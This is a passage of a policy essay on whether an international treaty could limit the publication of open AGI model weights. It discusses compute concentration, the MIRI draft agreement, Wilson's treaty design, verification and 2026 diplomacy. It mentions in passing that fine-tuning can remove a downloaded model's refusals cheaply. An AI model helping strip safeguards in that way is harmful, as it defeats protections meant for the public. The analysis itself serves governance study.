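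### Whether compute keeps AGI in a few countries

Fitzgerald and colleagues thought people could develop AGI wherever they could bring together research talent and "modest computing resources". If so, open code matters more than the location of today's projects, because a newcomer could supply the talent and computing resources. This may still be true of a hand-written AGI, but the best neural networks need computing resources that few countries have.

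Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, with computing power equal to about 81,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. According to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), it has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That would make Colossus 2 equal to more than a million H100s.

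Chip production is even more lopsided. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to have 73 times as much usable high-speed memory, which AI chips need, as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, NVIDIA's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives NVIDIA roughly 200 times Huawei's total computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

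This concentration is partly a policy choice. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper that argues for keeping American export controls, estimates that selling China three million NVIDIA H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

While compute stays this concentrated, the concentration does more to limit who can build a frontier model than open code does to expand that group. It does much less to limit who can use a published model. A small country short of chips could still run the model, but in fewer copies.

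Publishing methods also lowers the barrier, because every country gets them at once, whereas secret methods spread slowly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, about two and a half years from now, a data centre with 7% of the capacity of today's largest could train a model as good as the largest can train now, in the same amount of time. This doesn't mean that China would catch up, since the leader would also have advanced by then. But if a treaty aims to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger, the number of places able to cross it grows every year.

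The political geography has also changed since the surveys. An agreement among the United States and its allies would have covered most AGI projects in 2020, but it would now leave out most of the leading publishers of model weights. These are Chinese, so any agreement on open models would have to include China. China might also see a limit on publication as a larger sacrifice than the United States would, because it has less compute and open models are one of its main ways of competing.

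### Two designs for a treaty

Baum, who counted AGI projects in 2017, and the lawyer Grant Wilson had earlier argued for a treaty on dangerous new technologies in *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies* (Wilson and Baum, 2013). *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (Wilson, 2013) sets out a fuller design covering bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. A body of experts would regulate research in every member state and could act on "reasonable grounds for concern" without waiting for proof of danger.

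Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers advanced AI likely to cause human extinction. Their draft agreement concerns only AI and is much stricter. It would stop progress towards artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) before anyone built an AGI that could automate AI research. They think the halt might have to last decades, and accept that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

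| What a treaty has to settle | Wilson | Scher and colleagues | Difficulty that open release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Every state | The United States and China, then as many others as possible | Non-members can download whatever members publish |
| What it limits | Research that experts judge too dangerous | Large training runs, unmonitored groups of chips, some research | Models already public escape the limits |
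| How members check | Laboratories register and open their records to inspectors | Inspectors and sensors monitor chips, and states use their intelligence services | People using downloaded models are too many to inspect |
| How members answer a breach | Fines, and payment by governments for damage | Sanctions, with sabotage or military force as a last resort | No penalty retrieves the files |

### Who has to sign

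Wilson wants every state to join because researchers can move. When the United States was considering a ban on human cloning, the physicist Richard Seed threatened to do his cloning in Mexico or Japan. Publishing AI code from abroad would be even easier, since a file posted in one country is available in every other.

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both the United States and China might gain a couple of years before somebody else did. Those estimates probably shrink if the leaders publish their models before they pause, because a third country would start from the best public model instead of its own. It would still need a great many chips to go further.

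Under the MIRI draft, only members could buy AI chips or own large groups of them, which gives governments a strong reason to join. The chips also depend on a few main suppliers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest features. Taiwan's uncertain status need not be an obstacle, because Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the underlying treaty.

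Once code is public, access to it cannot serve in the same way as a reward for signing an agreement, because governments that refuse to sign can download it too.

### What a treaty can limit

The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the upper limit and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times, so the agreement would prohibit anyone from training either open model from scratch.

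The draft treats existing models more leniently. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations, and developers had published the weights of many. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using those. But they think governments could still prevent large modifications, and they propose a limit of 10^23 operations for further training.

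That limit would stop someone from turning an old model into a much better one, but not from removing its safeguards. Someone with a copy of Beam, for example, could train it on about 72 billion more tokens before needing approval, and removing a model's refusals takes far fewer.

The draft therefore depends on governments acting before anyone publishes a truly dangerous model. Scher and colleagues say that if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which would require more invasive measures. Inspectors could concentrate on one company's data centres if the model were closed, but they would have to look everywhere for copies of a published AGI.

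Research is harder to limit than compute, and the draft's rules on research directly affect openness. Members would have to prevent "prohibited research" and could not fund, teach or publish it. An international technical body would decide which research to prohibit and which only to monitor. The restrictions would cover methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of training it on scattered computers, and better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

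Scher and colleagues call these restrictions regrettable, but argue that without them a cap on compute would lose its value as methods improved. They compare their proposal to a 1946 American law that made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it. Courts have not settled whether that law is constitutional. In 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on publishing AI methods would probably face the same constitutional challenge, and its opponents could cite the encryption cases of the 1990s.

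Wilson prefers a lighter restriction. A body of experts would decide when the risks of publishing a finding outweighed the benefits, and scientists would then remove the sensitive details and publish the rest. This could work for papers, and perhaps for source code, since a developer can leave out one component. It hardly works for weights, because nobody knows which of a model's numbers hold its knowledge of viruses and would have to be left out.

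### Checking compliance

Inspectors can find large groups of chips fairly easily because they use so much electricity. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's capacity partly from satellite images and a model of its cooling equipment, and governments have better satellites than a research group. Small groups of chips are much harder to find. The next table combines two sets of estimates from Scher and colleagues. The last column applies three years of the threefold yearly improvement in methods.

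| Group of chips, in H100 equivalents | How hard it is to find | Time to perform 10^24 operations | Time to train an equally good model three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 6 minutes |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 1 hour |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 10 hours |
| 100 | Difficult | 4 months | 4 days |
| 16 | Very difficult | 2 years | 4 weeks |

A country could break such a limit with a small share of the world's compute. Horinger, though much smaller than Colossus 2, could do it in under four hours.

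The draft would require owners to keep any group of more than 16 H100 equivalents in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. At first, someone who secretly trained on 16 chips would need two years to reach the limit. After three years of improvement in methods, the same person could train an equally good model in a month. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop the publication of better methods, and this restriction is the most serious conflict between their plan and open research.

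The threshold also affects who could run open models unobserved. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, slightly less than the roughly 1,400 that Kimi K3 needs even when compressed, so users would need a monitored facility to hold the whole model in chip memory. Muse Spark Open, compressed the same way, would fit on six chips, too few to be monitored.

Verification requires knowing how chips are used as well as where they are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot tell how China uses its compute without a scheme that makes suppliers identify their customers, or something similar. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could enter declared facilities, measure their power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the work to check that the owner had described it truthfully. Members could also demand inspections of suspicious sites, up to 20 a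 year in any one country. But the whole Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would have to approve each of these. Either country could therefore block an inspection of itself, leaving the other to rely on spies and satellites.

Scher and colleagues also propose tracking the technical staff of the leading AI companies, whom they estimate at about 5,000, few enough for governments to plausibly interview and monitor. Wilson likewise wants states to keep the number of dangerous laboratories low enough to oversee. Publishing code works against both plans because it spreads the relevant skills and materials far beyond those few laboratories. Hugging Face alone had 8 million users in April 2025.

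### Answering a breach

A training run in a data centre takes time, which gives other governments a chance to stop it. Scher and colleagues propose that members of an international agreement start with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, members could sabotage the project, seize its chips or, as a last resort, attack the data centre.

Other governments have almost no time to respond to a forbidden publication. The draft agreement gives a government accused of a breach 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Code can spread faster than that, as the leaked code of Claude Code did within hours. Bombing the building where someone trained a model achieves nothing once its weights are on computers in fifty countries. Other governments could still shut down large data centres running the model, but these might belong to states that had done nothing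 wrong.

Wilson's penalties would make governments pay for significant damage if they had failed to regulate their laboratories properly. But when code is public, each government could blame another. A company in one country might publish a model, a user in a second might remove its safeguards, and a criminal in a third might run it on rented computers in a fourth. A treaty could settle this in advance by holding the country of first publication responsible, which would give that government a strong reason to examine models before release.

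The agreement would make leaving hard by requiring a departing state to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips. But the state would keep what its scientists had learned from published code, which would make leaving easier.

### How shared code could help

Supporters of openness can argue that secrecy makes agreement harder. Governments that cannot see a rival's AGI project may assume the worst and rush their own. Published code would show roughly how far the project has progressed, and sharing it might reduce the hostility that makes races dangerous.

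Arms control offers some support for this view. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other almost all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights. This data was evidence of what the missiles could do, not instructions for building them. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar exchange as an early step towards their agreement. Every year, the United States and China would tell each other the purpose, abilities and hardware of their most important AI systems, but keep the weights and algorithms to themselves.

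The argument about inspection is stronger. A developer that wanted approval for a medium-sized training run would have to show inspectors all its code and data, and Scher and colleagues admit that secrets could leak in the process. A developer with public code has much less to lose. Scientists from small countries could also check the code themselves instead of trusting American and Chinese inspectors. But public code helps only with training runs that a state declares, and a state that wanted to cheat could publish one program and run another somewhere else.

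Shared code might also persuade smaller states to join a treaty. Giving up AGI research while two great powers keep the best systems looks like a bad deal for them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty addressed a similar complaint by promising members the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology. Free access for everyone would not be a reason to join, since non-members would have it too, and code shared only among members would probably leak. But members could promise to keep publishing useful models below an agreed level of danger. A small state could keep its downloaded copies even if it later fell out with Washington or Beijing, so its access to them would not depend on anyone's promise.

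Such a promise is compatible with a ban on publishing the most dangerous systems. It is harder to settle who decides which systems the ban covers. In Wilson's design, member states could overrule the experts by a majority or two-thirds vote. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China would each have a veto, and other countries would have little say unless those two admitted them to the Council. People who support open code because they distrust concentrated power have good reason to prefer Wilson's design. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, one to ten people might control superintelligence.

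### What governments and companies have offered

Diplomacy in 2026 has not come close to producing either treaty. Xi Jinping's July speech calling for open source suggests a ban on publication is less likely, but the speech is not binding. China's draft export controls would affect Chinese developers more directly if officials blocked a release by refusing a licence.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington on 25 September. According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), the White House announced a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity. Beijing did not immediately comment on the announcement. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to speed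 up work on military crisis communications.

A U.S.-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Its name reflects another result of the summit, where, according to the White House, the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

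None of this restricts what developers publish, but the channel could still be useful. Scher and colleagues list AI hotlines among the steps governments could take immediately. If a Chinese company's hosted model attacked American computers, the US government could ask the Chinese government to have it switched off. If the attacker were using a downloaded copy, the Chinese government could offer advice but could not shut the copy down. A warning before a risky release would be more useful than a call afterwards, and the two governments could agree to warn each other without banning anything. Scher and colleagues also suggest that the United States work with China on standards for open-weight models that might help people make biological or other weapons of mass destruction.

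Britain has proposed a broader set of principles. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could reach the governments that matter most.

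As announced, the proposal would not bind developers who publish their code. Governments could turn two of its principles into useful laws by requiring independent tests before a release and disclosure of the results. Human oversight is much harder to guarantee once an AGI has been downloaded. A government that took the oversight principle literally might have to forbid the release of any AGI that could act on its own, which would be a much larger step than the announcement suggests.

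On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that a laboratory would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure is perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

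Open weights have one advantage for an international agreement, because anyone can measure a published model's perplexity without trusting its developer. But users can train the model further, so it might cross an agreed limit after its release, when no laboratory is responsible for it. A bigger difficulty is that users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, so a fair agreement would need stricter conditions for open weights.

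Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but criticised the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), arguing that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The agreement would also bind only the companies that joined it. If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, the leading publishers of weights, stayed out, they would catch up while closed American laboratories held themselves back.

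### Norms about publication

Researchers might restrain themselves without a treaty. Scher and colleagues cite the 1975 Asilomar conference as an example. Biologists had paused recombinant DNA research, and at the conference they agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. Scher and colleagues expect social pressure to work on AI researchers too, since most want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Governments that wanted to restrict research could therefore start by restricting its publication and funding.

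Wilson puts less trust in scientists to judge their own work, because they want profits, breakthroughs and a lead over their rivals. In 2011, researchers engineered a bird flu virus that spread easily between ferrets, and an American advisory board recommended withholding the details. The researchers had complied when Wilson wrote, but the board had no power to make them. The board later reversed its recommendation, and journals published the work in 2012. Wilson proposes professional bodies modelled on the associations that license American lawyers. These bodies could punish members who broke the rules and require all members to report colleagues who did.

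AGI developers had no comparable norm in 2020, when Fitzgerald and colleagues saw little sign that the debate about publication had affected the developers' projects. Z.ai's two-week delay in 2026 suggests that a Chinese publisher now feels some pressure to show caution, though one company's decision is not yet a norm. Professional bodies could influence companies and universities, which need to hire people in good standing, but would have less influence over projects outside any institution, most of which published their code in 2020.
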